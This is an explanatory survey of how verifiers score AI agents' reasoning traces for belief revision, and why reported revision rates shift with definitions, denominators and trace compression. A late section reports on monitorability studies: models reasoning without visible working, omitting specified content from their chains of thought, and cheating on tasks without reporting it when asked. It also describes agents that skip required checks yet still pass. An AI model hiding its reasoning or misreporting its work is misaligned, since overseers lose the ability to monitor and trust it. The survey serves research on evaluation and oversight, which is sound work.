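# Scoring AI agents' reasoning traces with verifiers: how verifiers are built, tested and misled, and what this does to reported belief-revision rates

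## Traces, verifiers and belief revision: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool (such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a simulated chemistry bench), reads the result, and repeats until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. The record of one such run is its trace. Traces can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so researchers often use a verifier, which is a program or a second model that reads a trace and returns a label or a score. Adding up the labels over many traces gives a rate. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports, from labels counted this way, that agents revise a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces. That figure depends on the verifier as well as on the agents, much as a measured infection rate depends on the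 test.

Belief revision is a change in what the agent holds to be true in response to evidence. It is harder to score than most things an agent does because beliefs, unlike tool calls, are not events in the log.

### What a trace contains

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that testing an agent always means testing both the model and its harness (or scaffold), the software that processes inputs and runs the tools. The same model can produce a rather different trace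 in a different harness.

Much of this work uses a format called ReAct, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced as a way of prompting. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately: a model either reasoned in text without touching anything outside itself, or issued actions without explaining them. Yao and colleagues enlarged the agent's set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action taken from $L$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and brings nothing back; all it does is add text to the context from which the model produces its next output. An ordinary action, such as a search for a Wikipedia page, does bring something back, and that is the observation. A ReAct trace therefore reads thought, action, observation, thought, action, observation, and so on to the answer. Mohammadi (2026),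 in *trajectory-judge*, writes the same thing compactly as

$$\tau = (g, s_0, \dots, s_{T-1}, a), \qquad s_t = (h_t, c_t, o_t),$$

with $g$ the user's request, $a$ the final reply, and each step $s_t$ made up of a thought $h_t$, a tool call $c_t$ and an observation $o_t$.

In ReAct, Yao and colleagues strictly alternated thoughts and actions for question answering. For longer tasks, such as moving objects around a simulated house, they let the model decide when to write a thought, and it did so only occasionally. It is therefore normal for ReAct output to contain several actions in a row with no reasoning between them, which makes the model's beliefs harder to infer from its thoughts.

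### Why score the trace and not only the answer

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that comparing a model's final answer with a known right one is simple, objective and easy to repeat across models. It criticizes this method because a model can also reach the right answer by memorization, by a spurious correlation, or by a chain of reasoning whose errors cancel out. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of cancelling errors. A model asked to find 15% of 80 says it will multiply 80 by 0.2, writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12, which is correct. But 0.2 is the wrong multiplier, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the second mistake undoes the first.

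Advani collected 10,734 step-by-step traces from three small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters, and now dated) and had three language models score every step as 0, 0.5 or 1. He called a trace flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, rested on flawed reasoning. It would be unwise to rely on the exact figures, because one wrong step makes a four-step trace flawed (an average of 0.75) but not a five-step trace (exactly 0.8). In 2022, Yao and colleagues read a small sample of correct answers by hand and found invented facts or reasoning behind 6% of those from ReAct and 14% of those from reasoning without tools. Both studies found the problem, but their rates are hard to compare because the models, tasks and definitions of "flawed" differ.

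Agents can also get the right result while skipping part of the job. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent must confirm that a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. An agent that skips the check but refunds the correct amount sends the customer the same reply as one that made the check, so nobody who reads only the request and the reply can tell the two runs apart. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such cases "corrupt success" and documents them in state-of-the-art agents on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service.

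An agent can also score well for its process and still get the answer wrong. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a particular race, and wrote a checklist of twelve steps that a careful agent should take. An agent built on GPT-4.1 got the total right but added up the points without using the code interpreter, as the checklist required, and scored 84 out of 100 for compliance. An agent built on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the total wrong.

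A drawback of process scoring is that somebody has to decide in advance what a good process looks like. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A checklist would penalize agents for solutions like this fairly often, and I suspect most often on open-ended tasks.

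Belief revision, though, can hardly be measured without the trace. An agent that held the right belief from the start and one that began with a wrong belief and abandoned it give the same answer, so any evidence of the difference would have to be in the trace.

### Four kinds of verifier

A programmatic checker is a verifier made of fixed rules in code, with no model call. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes one that compares what the agent searched for, opened and cited with a written contract of what it had to check and was allowed to see. In one case study, two leading language models scored an agent's plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended. The checker scored it 0. Checkers need little computation and always give the same trace the same label, but they miss whatever their rules leave out. Mohammadi's eight-rule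 checker caught every planted fault (an error put into a run on purpose) of four types but none of two other types, because no rule covered them.

A language-model judge is a language model prompted with the trace and a rubric. Gritta and colleagues scored their checklists by giving a judge the whole trace and a series of yes-or-no questions. The compliance score was the share of yes answers. A judge can handle free text and routes to the answer that no programmer foresaw. But as Anthropic notes, its labels can change from one run to the next, and it needs calibration against human graders.

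An agentic verifier is a language-model judge that can also use tools to query the trace or the environment. For example, it can open a file to check whether the file changed, whereas an ordinary judge sees only the text it is given and has to guess if the trace does not show the file. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) counts a verifier as agentic only if it carries out a check and uses the result, so several copies of a judge voting on the same text do not qualify.

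A trained step scorer, also called a process reward model, gives each reasoning step a score. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes one for data-analysis agents. The scorer treats a thought, an action and an observation as one step, reads it along with everything that came before, and returns a number. The sum or average of these numbers is the trace's score. The choice between them matters, because one disastrous step barely changes an average over forty steps. Human-labelled reasoning steps have been available for some years in mathematics but are newer for tool-using agents. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides a set for testing how well models judge individual steps by these agents.

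### From labels to a rate

To calculate a belief-revision rate, researchers first choose the unit to label, which may be a step, a pair of steps or the whole trace. The verifier then labels each unit. If the units are smaller than a trace, a further rule combines their labels into a verdict on the trace, such as "count it if any step is a revision". Finally, researchers divide the number of traces with a revision by a total, which may be all traces or only those with evidence that called for a revision. Suppose a verifier records a revision in 20 of 100 traces, and only 40 of the 100, including those 20, contained such evidence. The rate is 20% of all traces or 50% of those with such evidence, and both figures are correct.

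All this assumes that the labels are right. Two numbers describe how often they are. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the verifier flags, and specificity is the share of true non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Mohammadi could compute both exactly, because he had planted the faults himself in runs that were otherwise correct. Here are the counts for a judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply:

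| | Run really faulty (300) | Run really clean (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 184 (true positives) | 33 (false positives) |
| Judge does not flag it | 116 (false negatives) | 67 (true negatives) |

Its sensitivity is 61% (184/300) and its specificity is 67% (67/100). When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check every step, it flagged 257 of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. Both the input and the instruction changed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the full trace alone.

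Neither number is useful without the other. A smaller model in the same test flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a sensitivity of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs. A report that gave only its sensitivity would have made it look like the best verifier in the test.

Both types of error affect the reported rate. The judge in the table flagged 217 of 400 runs, or 54%, although 75% were faulty. If only 5% of the runs had been faulty, a judge with the same error rates would have flagged about 34%, and nearly all of the flagged runs would have been clean. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge's raw share of positive labels tends to be too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common. The same arithmetic applies to belief revision, where a "flag" means that the verifier records a revision.

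### A trace to work with

The following trace is invented, but ion identification is one of the domains in which Ríos-García and colleagues tested their agents. In the trace, the agent has to identify the one unknown metal ion in a solution.

| Step | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: the ion is probably silver. |
| 2 | Action: add chloride. Observation: a white precipitate forms. |
| 3 | Thought: this fits silver. |
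| 4 | Action: heat the mixture. Observation: the precipitate dissolves. |
| 5 | Action: add chromate. Observation: a yellow precipitate forms. |
| 6 | Answer: lead. |

According to Moorpark College's laboratory manual *Qualitative Analysis of Group I Cations*, three metal ions form chlorides that are insoluble in cold water, namely silver, lead and mercury(I). All three chlorides are white, so the thought at step 3 is true but weak, since the precipitate fits lead just as well as silver. Heating distinguishes the two. Lead chloride dissolves in hot water, whereas the solubility of silver chloride "is not affected by changes in temperature", according to a chemistry text from Macmillan. The evidence therefore turns against silver at step 4. The yellow precipitate at step 5 is lead chromate, the usual confirmation of lead.

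The answer is right, so an outcome check passes the run. But the trace contains no thought after step 3, and the agent never mentions silver again. A programmatic checker that compares the first guess with the final answer would find a change from silver to lead. A checker that searches for an explicit retraction would find nothing. A language-model judge could go either way, depending on its rubric and on how much it infers from the gap between steps 4 and 6. The trace also doesn't show whether the agent revised a belief. It may have dropped silver when the precipitate dissolved, or only when the yellow appeared, or it may never have held silver as more than a first guess worth testing. Researchers who define revision differently disagree about cases like this.

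## Deciding what counts as a belief revision

An operational definition of belief revision is the rule a verifier uses to decide whether a revision occurred. It must specify which entries in a trace express a belief and what kind of change in them counts. Researchers use at least five such rules. Depending on the rule, an agent revises a belief when it changes its answer, admits an error, replaces a hypothesis because of evidence, changes a recorded probability, or holds a belief that matches what the evidence supports. An agent can satisfy some of these rules and not others, so the same traces can give very different revision rates.

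### A changed answer

The simplest method is to ask the model for its answer several times and count a revision whenever the answer changes. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) used this method in *AbductionBench* to test threat attribution, which means working out which hacking group was behind an attack. They split the evidence in each case over four to six turns. At each turn, the model received a few more items, such as the attackers' motives, techniques and past incidents, and named one group. It could see all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers, but could not request more evidence. They tested eight models on 50 cases each.

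In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right last one, and 2 went the other way. In the other 77 episodes with a change, the last answer was neither better nor worse than the first. Qwen-3.5-2B, one of the smallest models, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes, more than twice the average, but never named the right group. Counting changed answers would make it look like one of the models most responsive to evidence.

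The episodes that began with a wrong answer are more informative on their own. The accuracies Salimi and colleagues report imply that there were 326 of these, of which 7 (2%) ended with the right answer. This 2% is not a clean measure of stubbornness, because the evidence may have been too thin or too hard to interpret. Even the best model ended with the right answer in only 44% of its cases. The models also ran with their built-in reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

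Deciding whether two answers are the same is also difficult in practice. Sednit and APT28 are names for one group, so a program that compares strings would record a revision when a model only switched names. Salimi and colleagues used a language-model judge to compare each answer with the correct group, but did not test the judge systematically.

The changed-answer rule misses an agent that becomes much less confident but keeps its answer. It also counts changes for the worse. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, made the agent commit to an answer just before and just after each tool call. In 309 of the sampled calls, the agent's first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and in 43 of those (13.9%) the agent switched to a wrong answer. The changed-answer rule would count all 43 as belief revisions. A model labeled which outputs were wrong,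 so the percentage is approximate.

### An admission of error

A verifier can instead look for a passage where the agent writes that it, or its earlier evidence, was wrong. A keyword rule may be enough to find the most obvious cases. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (Mittal, 2026) gives the numbers needed to calculate how much a revision rate falls when only revisions with such an admission are counted.

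Mittal started with ReAct runs that had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages. In each run, Mittal corrupted one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with working tools. The experiment covered six kinds of corruption, three models and 3,175 corrupted runs. Of the runs that a judge scored, 87.5% still ended with the correct answer, "while 54.8% do so without explicitly acknowledging that earlier evidence was wrong".

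The 54.8% is most naturally read as a share of all judged runs, like the 87.5% in the same sentence. Subtracting it from 87.5% leaves 32.7% of judged runs in which the agent was correct and explicitly acknowledged the error. Requiring an acknowledgement therefore cuts the rate by nearly two thirds. If the 54.8% were a share of the correct runs only, which fits the wording less well, the rate would still fall to 39.6%.

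A third rule would require an acknowledgement but not a correct answer. Its rate would be between 32.7% and 45.2%, depending on how many of the runs that ended wrong (12.5%) also contained an acknowledgement.

It is hard to know which of these figures is closest to the true rate of belief revision. Some agents that ended with the right answer may have made a silent revision, a change of belief that shows in later actions or answers but is never stated. Others may have known the answer from training and never believed the corrupted output, so they had nothing to revise. Requiring only a correct answer counts both groups as having revised their beliefs, while requiring an admission excludes both.

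The rate also depends on which errors the researchers plant. In Mittal's runs, agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice wrong evidence that read fluently. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of 1,920 trials with six models, found the same pattern. Agents treated a tool failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong, so a verifier that accepts every admission of error will count some false alarms as revisions.

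An agent can also notice an error and do nothing useful about it. *RITE* (2026) tested shopping agents with tool errors that produced no warning. Depending on the model, agents noticed the error in 21% to 34% of runs. GLM-5.2 noticed it in 21.7%, but called the faulty tool again in only 7.1%. In one run, an agent worked out the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, but then changed its definition of the time period and chose the wrong item. The agent had corrected its belief about the timestamps, but a verifier that requires a correct final answer would not count this as a belief revision, because the agent later made a different mistake.

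### Replaced hypotheses and recorded probabilities

Neither a changed answer nor an admission shows that evidence caused the change. A stricter verifier checks for a chain in which the agent holds a hypothesis, receives evidence against it and replaces it. Ríos-García and colleagues obtained their 26% figure with such a rule, by matching patterns in a graph of labelled steps. This is harder in ordinary traces, where somebody has to infer the links between steps.

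*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) avoids much of this inference by making the agent keep a log. In its harness, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, the agent registers each hypothesis $H$ with a probability $P(H)$ that it is true. To change the probability, the agent must attach a piece of evidence and give a reason. It may declare a hypothesis supported only when $P(H) \geq 0.8$ and refuted only when $P(H) \leq 0.2$. It may refine or merge hypotheses only if they already have attached evidence or a verdict.

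In one run, the agent tried to explain how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave an explanation based on electron spin and distortion a probability of 0.50, which the evidence lowered to 0.14. The agent replaced it with a refined explanation, whose probability started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then searched elsewhere. A program can read both refutations and the replacement directly from the log.

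When probabilities are recorded, a verifier can also count a change in probability as a revision, but the builder has to choose how large the change must be. Another hypothesis in the study started at 0.35 and fell to 0.16, which was low enough for the agent to declare it refuted. This is a revision under a rule that counts any change, but not under one that requires the probability to cross 0.5, because the agent already thought the hypothesis was probably false. Both rules seem reasonable, but the first measures whether the agent responded to evidence and the second whether it changed its mind.

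Takahara and Mizoguchi compared their agent with one that planned, acted and replanned without the log. Both agents used GPT-5.5, had the same goal and computing tools, and were run three times each. Of the planning agent's relevant steps, 83% were tests and 0% were belief updates. The agent with the protocol followed an evidence step with a belief update 78% of the time.

That comparison is less dramatic than it looks because updates were counted in two different ways. In the protocol runs, a program counted an update whenever the agent's evidence tool changed a probability. The planning agent had no such tool, so GPT-5.5 looked for updates in the agent's free text. The 0% means that GPT-5.5 found no stated updates in three runs, but the planning agent may have updated without stating it. The protocol also changes the agent's behaviour, since the instructions tell the agent to manage its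 hypotheses and the tool prompts it for a new probability with each piece of evidence. A rate measured in agents with a log should therefore not be quoted for agents without one.

The probabilities are also the agent's own estimates, and they can move by the wrong amount. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 probability estimates by Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, with two sets of calculated answers in two-player poker. One set used only the cards, and the other also used what the opponent had done. The model's estimates were slightly closer to the set that ignored the opponent. A rule that counts any movement as a revision would not detect this kind of error.

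### A belief that fits the evidence

The most demanding rule compares the agent's belief with the belief that the evidence supports. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) could do this exactly in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* because they used small artificial problems with a fixed list of possible answers. They call the skill they tested Contextual Belief Management.

In one task the model has to find the fault in a circuit with two resistors, R1 and R2. There are six possible faults: a dead battery, an open switch, and a break or a short in either resistor. The first reading shows current in the main line, which rules out the battery and the switch. The second shows no current through R1, which leaves a break in R1 or a short in R2. The third shows a voltage across R1, which leaves only the break in R1. After each reading the model has to list every fault that is still possible, and a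 program checks the list.

Let $S^*_t$ be the set of answers the evidence allows at turn $t$, and $\hat{S}_t$ the set the model gives. The model is right at that turn only if $\hat{S}_t = S^*_t$. Xu and colleagues used this comparison to define three failures, and tested each on its own set of problems. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on circuits and on a second task, in which the model works out a hidden rule about triples of numbers.

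| Failure | Definition | Hidden rule | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | The right set stays the same ($S^*_t = S^*_{t-1}$), but the model gives a wrong one | 47.0% | 43.2% |
| Failed Update | A correction to earlier evidence changes the right set ($S^*_t \neq S^*_{t-1}$), and the model gives a wrong one | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Failed Isolation | The model is right without irrelevant text, but wrong when the text is added | 83.7% | 95.4% |

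The model attempted each problem three times and failed if it made the error even once. A model with an independent 20% chance of failing each attempt would have a reported failure rate of 49%, so these figures are not comparable with rates from single runs. Failed Updates also include cases where the model changed its answer to the wrong set, so a Failed Update does not necessarily mean that the model kept its original answer.

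Requiring an exact match is harsh on a model that is nearly right. When Xu and colleagues trained models on these tasks, they used a softer score, the size of the overlap between the two sets divided by the size of their union:

$$\frac{|\hat{S}_t \cap S^*_t|}{|\hat{S}_t \cup S^*_t|}.$$

A model that listed both the break in R1 and the short in R2 when only the break was possible would score ½ instead of 0.

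The drawback of this definition is that applying it requires knowing what the evidence supports. A program can compute that for a circuit with six possible faults, but not for an open research question like those Takahara and Mizoguchi gave their agents. For such questions, a verifier depends on a person's or a model's opinion of what the agent should have concluded.

Formal theories of belief revision offer another standard, but it is hard to apply to agents. *AGM-Bench* tests language models against the AGM postulates, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's classical rules for rational revision. One postulate, Success, requires a reasoner to accept the new information. This makes sense when the information is known to be true, but tool outputs are sometimes false. In the 43 cases from *ToolGate*, an agent that took the tool's output as its new information obeyed Success and ended with a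 wrong answer. The usual fix is to treat the new information as "the tool returned this value" and let the agent decide whether to believe the value.

### Warranted and unwarranted revision

A revision is warranted if the evidence the agent received calls for it. If a user merely says "that's wrong" and the agent abandons a well-checked answer, the agent has changed its mind, but nobody should score this as a success. Most of the rules above would count it anyway, because the answer changes and the agent will probably apologize for an error.

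Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, separated good changes from bad ones by controlling whether the criticism was correct. A false reversal occurs when mistaken criticism leads an agent to break correct work. When the criticism is valid, the outcome is a successful correction if the agent fixes the fault and a missed correction if the fault remains.

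Bui also tested a remedy. Before reading the user's reply, the agent writes a private list of its main claims, the checks behind them and its confidence in each. When criticized, it consults the list, keeps the claims it has verified and investigates the rest. In one experiment, five Gemini models responded to criticism of 100 finished reports and calculations, 75 of them sound and 25 flawed.

| | Ordinary agent | Agent with a prior list |
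|---|---|---|
| False reversals (of 75 sound drafts) | 41 | 9 |
| Successful corrections (of 25 flawed drafts) | 24 | 23 |
| All drafts that went from right to wrong or wrong to right | 65 | 32 |
| Drafts that were right at the end | 58 | 89 |

With the list, the agent made nearly as many of the warranted changes and far fewer of the unwarranted ones. A verifier that counted every change in the third row would report that the list halved the revision rate, from 65% to 32%, which could wrongly suggest that the agent had become worse at making warranted changes.

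When the agent wrote the same list after reading the complaint, it still made 34 false reversals, so the timing matters a lot. In a larger test on code, where the complaint gave no failing case, Bui found that ordinary agents reversed a correct judgement in 12.2% of checks (744 of 6,074), compared with 0.02% (1 of 6,130) for agents that had recorded their judgement beforehand.

An agent could keep false reversals low by ignoring all criticism. Bui tried increasingly forceful prompts telling agents to stand firm. These reduced false reversals, but the agents also rejected more of the valid hints. Balanced accuracy accounts for both errors by averaging the share of sound work kept and the share of flawed work fixed. For the drafts in the table, it rises from 0.71 to 0.90.

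Pressure can also come from text that isn't a complaint. Xu and colleagues added irrelevant text to their puzzles that flattered the model, appealed to authority or applied stress, and the appeals to authority caused the most errors. Their puzzles clearly define what counts as evidence, unlike real conversations, where a complaint from an expert is some evidence even without details. Bui's simulated users mostly made brief objections, which are easier to classify than a message that mixes a valid point with a mistaken one.

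Researchers also choose between two standards for what counts as warranted. Bui checks whether the work was right, whereas Xu and colleagues check what the evidence supports. The two usually agree, but an agent that abandons a true belief because of convincing but false evidence has reasoned well and ended up wrong. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may care mostly about whether its answers are true. For a claim about how agents reason, the standard should be the evidence they had.

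### Choosing the denominator

An occasion for revising is a point in a trace where the evidence received calls for a change of belief. A trace may contain none, for example if the agent's first hypothesis was correct. Including such traces in the total can reverse a comparison between agents. Here is an invented example with 100 traces from each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
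| Traces with an occasion for revising | 20 | 60 |
| Traces with a warranted revision | 10 | 24 |
| Rate over all traces | 10% | 24% |
| Rate over traces with an occasion | 50% | 40% |

Agent A usually starts with the right hypothesis, so it rarely has to abandon it. Over all traces, Agent B's revision rate is more than twice A's. But in traces where the evidence called for a revision, A revised more often. The second rate better measures how agents respond to contrary evidence, and the first mostly reflects how often they started with the wrong hypothesis.

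Counting individual occasions gives yet another rate. If each of B's 60 traces contained three occasions, and B revised once in each of 24 traces, its rate per occasion would be 24 out of 180, or 13%. Reports should state which unit they use, because later papers can cite the rate without making the unit clear. Ríos-García and colleagues give their 26% as a share of traces, but Takahara and Mizoguchi cite it as about a quarter of "cases", which a reader could easily take to mean individual refutations.

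A rate per occasion has its own weakness because agents influence how many occasions they meet. An agent that never runs a test that could refute its hypothesis will have no occasions and so no failures. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol runs, no hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 fell below 0.5. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that either those hypotheses deserved their high probabilities or the agent did not test them severely enough. It therefore helps to report the number of occasions next to the rate.

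Researchers can also control when an agent has reason to revise a belief. Salimi and colleagues gave every model the same evidence in the same order, so no model could avoid the inconvenient items. Xu and colleagues went further and kept only corrections that changed the right answer, so every test of updating gave the model a real reason to revise. Mittal planted a false tool output, which doesn't guarantee such a reason. If the agent makes no later call that contradicts the false output, and has no other reason to doubt it, it never receives evidence that would call for a revision.

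Unwarranted revisions need a separate denominator that counts only the points where the agent should have kept its belief, such as Bui's 75 sound drafts. A single revision rate that pooled these with the 25 flawed drafts would change with the mix of drafts, even if the agents behaved the same way.

### The silver and lead trace under each definition

In the ion-identification trace, the agent first guessed silver and finally answered lead. It had one occasion to revise its first guess, at step 4, when the precipitate dissolved on heating and left lead as the only candidate.

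| Definition | Belief revision? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The stated answer changes | Yes, if the first guess counts as an answer | Silver at step 1, lead at step 6. A verifier that reads only formal answers finds just one and cannot record a change |
| The agent admits an error | No | The agent never mentions silver again after step 3 |
| Evidence leads to a replaced hypothesis | Depends on the rule | The order of steps 4 to 6 suggests a link, but the agent never writes one |
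| A recorded probability moves | Cannot be scored | "Probably" is the only sign of confidence, and no number appears |
| The belief matches the evidence | Yes at the end, unknown at step 4 | Lead is the only ion left, but the agent states no belief between steps 3 and 6 |
| The change is warranted | Yes, if there was a change | Heating ruled out silver, and lead is correct |

If every trace in a study were like this one, the belief-revision rate would be 0% under a verifier that requires an admission and 100% under one that compares the first guess with the final answer.

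A builder can avoid forcing such traces into a single yes or no by giving each occasion two labels, one for whether the agent's belief changed as the evidence required and one for whether the agent stated the change. The silver and lead trace would then be a warranted but unstated revision. That label is correct only if "probably silver" expressed a belief. A builder who treats it as a guess to be tested should leave the trace out of the denominator.

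## What the trace shows and what it leaves out

The silver and lead trace is hard to label because it contains no statement of what the agent believed between steps 3 and 6. In a real study, such a gap could occur because the agent wrote nothing, the company running the model withheld what it wrote, or the researchers cut the passage before the verifier read the trace.

### Choices made before scoring

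Some companies return all of a model's written reasoning, some return a summary, and some return nothing. Summaries are a particular problem because even a good one tends to leave out a belief that the agent held for one paragraph and then dropped. If the agent wrote "probably silver" and later "no, silver chloride wouldn't dissolve", but the summary mentions only lead, a verifier will find no revision.

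Researchers then cut the text into steps. Tool calls are convenient places to cut, but the reasoning between two calls can run to thousands of words and contain several changes of mind. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) made finer cuts. They collected reasoning from 12 models on eight sets of test questions and started a new step at any sentence that began with one of 5,464 three-word openings, such as "wait let me". Each opening consisted of common words and appeared in at least 100 traces and three of the question sets. They grouped the openings by meaning into seven kinds, including inferring, hypothesizing and backtracking.

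How a trace is cut into steps can change the reported rate of belief revision. Suppose a model writes "The product is 12. Wait, let me check. Yes, 12." This contains no change of belief, but if it is cut into three steps, the middle one looks like the start of a revision. A verifier that reads steps one at a time can count it as a revision because the confirmation is in the next step. A verifier that reads a long trace in windows has a similar problem when a belief and its refutation fall into different windows.

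Lee, Queen and Zou also removed truncated and malformed traces, which left 44,662. A run is truncated, or censored, when a step limit, token limit or server failure cuts it off before the agent finishes. Removing these runs could bias a belief-revision rate. Long runs are the most likely to hit a limit, and some are probably long because the agent was stuck on a wrong belief. Dropping them would hide those failures, but counting them as "no revision" would penalize agents that were about to revise.

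A verifier that isn't given the tool outputs can still find a revision that the agent states, but it can't tell whether the evidence called for one, or detect that the agent replaced a tool's value with another without saying so. The verifier should be given each output as the agent received it. Many harnesses shorten long outputs, and if the refuting line was in the part removed, the agent had no reason to revise.

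### Whether verdicts survive a shortened trace

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much hidden evidence matters. They took about 2,200 finished traces and pairs of traces with known labels, and had language-model judges assess each one in full and again with part of it hidden. They hid evidence in three ways:

- Merging: several tool calls and their results appear as one larger action.
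- Delegation: part of the work appears only as a request to another agent and the result it returned.
- Compaction: a marker replaces an earlier stretch of the trace, while the most recent evidence stays.

Sheshanarayana and Goli kept the run, the correct label and the judge the same. They call the survival of a correct verdict "verification transport". Transport fails when a verdict that was correct on the full trace becomes wrong or disappears. Across seven models and four ways of judging, this happened to 31.0% of correct verdicts under merging, 30.9% under delegation and 20.3% under compaction.

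The way of judging made a large difference. These are the results under merging for three of the four:

| How the judge worked | Correct verdicts lost | Became wrong | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the trace and answered | 16.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Named its evidence and checked that it was sufficient | 34.5% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Did the same, then audited its own verdict | 49.3% | 9.4% | 39.9% |

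The simplest judge lost the fewest correct verdicts, but nearly all of those it lost became wrong verdicts, which can't be told apart from correct ones in the data. The more careful judges mostly stopped giving verdicts. Missing verdicts are easier to deal with when calculating a rate, because they can be counted and reported. An agentic verifier that could request the hidden evidence still lost 25.0% of its correct verdicts, so a judge that can look things up won't necessarily do so. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since each judging method started from its own set of correct verdicts.

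Part of the loss comes from unstable judges rather than hidden evidence. Under merging, judges lost 31 of every 100 correct verdicts. Restoring the hidden steps recovered about 27 of them but lost about 4 of the 69 that had survived, so 7 or 8 of the 100 were still wrong or missing with all the evidence restored. Many of the original correct verdicts may also have been lucky. On ATBench, a set of tool-use traces with safety labels, the simplest judges mostly had a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 62% on full traces.

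In a smaller test with two models, Sheshanarayana and Goli varied what they restored to the shortened traces. Asking again with the same shortened trace recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts, another sign that verdicts are unstable. Adding the order and names of the tool calls recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring everything, including the inputs, outputs and text, recovered 74% to 83%, so a list of tool calls is a poor substitute for their contents. Hiding less evidence helped only modestly. Judges lost 17% to 24% of correct verdicts when a quarter of the eligible evidence was hidden, and 21% to 31% when three quarters was hidden.

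None of the four benchmarks in the study labels belief revision. The 20.3% figure may well understate how much compaction impairs a judge's ability to recognize it, because a judge can often tell from recent evidence whether the last step was correct or safe, but also needs the earlier belief to recognize a revision. But real agents often replace old history with a written summary, which may preserve more than the bare marker used in this experiment.

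### Changes of belief that are never written down

Even a complete trace contains only what the model wrote. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any working, and they are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), notes that models still struggle to keep up such omissions over very long texts, and that AISI gave no figure for how often the omissions occur in ordinary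 use.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without one if their initial training made them better at predicting text, or if their architecture was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Wang and colleagues call the ability to reason without a chain of thought and the ability to control its contents imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect the problem to grow as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found little such control in the leading models of the time.

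These studies didn't measure belief revision. But an agent that can work out more without writing it down can presumably also abandon a hypothesis without writing that down, and some of the unacknowledged recoveries in Mittal's experiment may be examples. A verifier that relies on the text would then miss more revisions in newer models, so the reported rate could fall from one generation to the next even if agents revised their beliefs just as often.

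Asking an agent afterwards is not a dependable way to learn what its trace left out. When AISI tested whether models cheat on tasks, the models often did not reason about cheating in their chains of thought and did not reliably report it when asked. The problem may be smaller for belief revision, because an agent usually has less to gain from hiding an ordinary change of mind.

### Revision language that changes little

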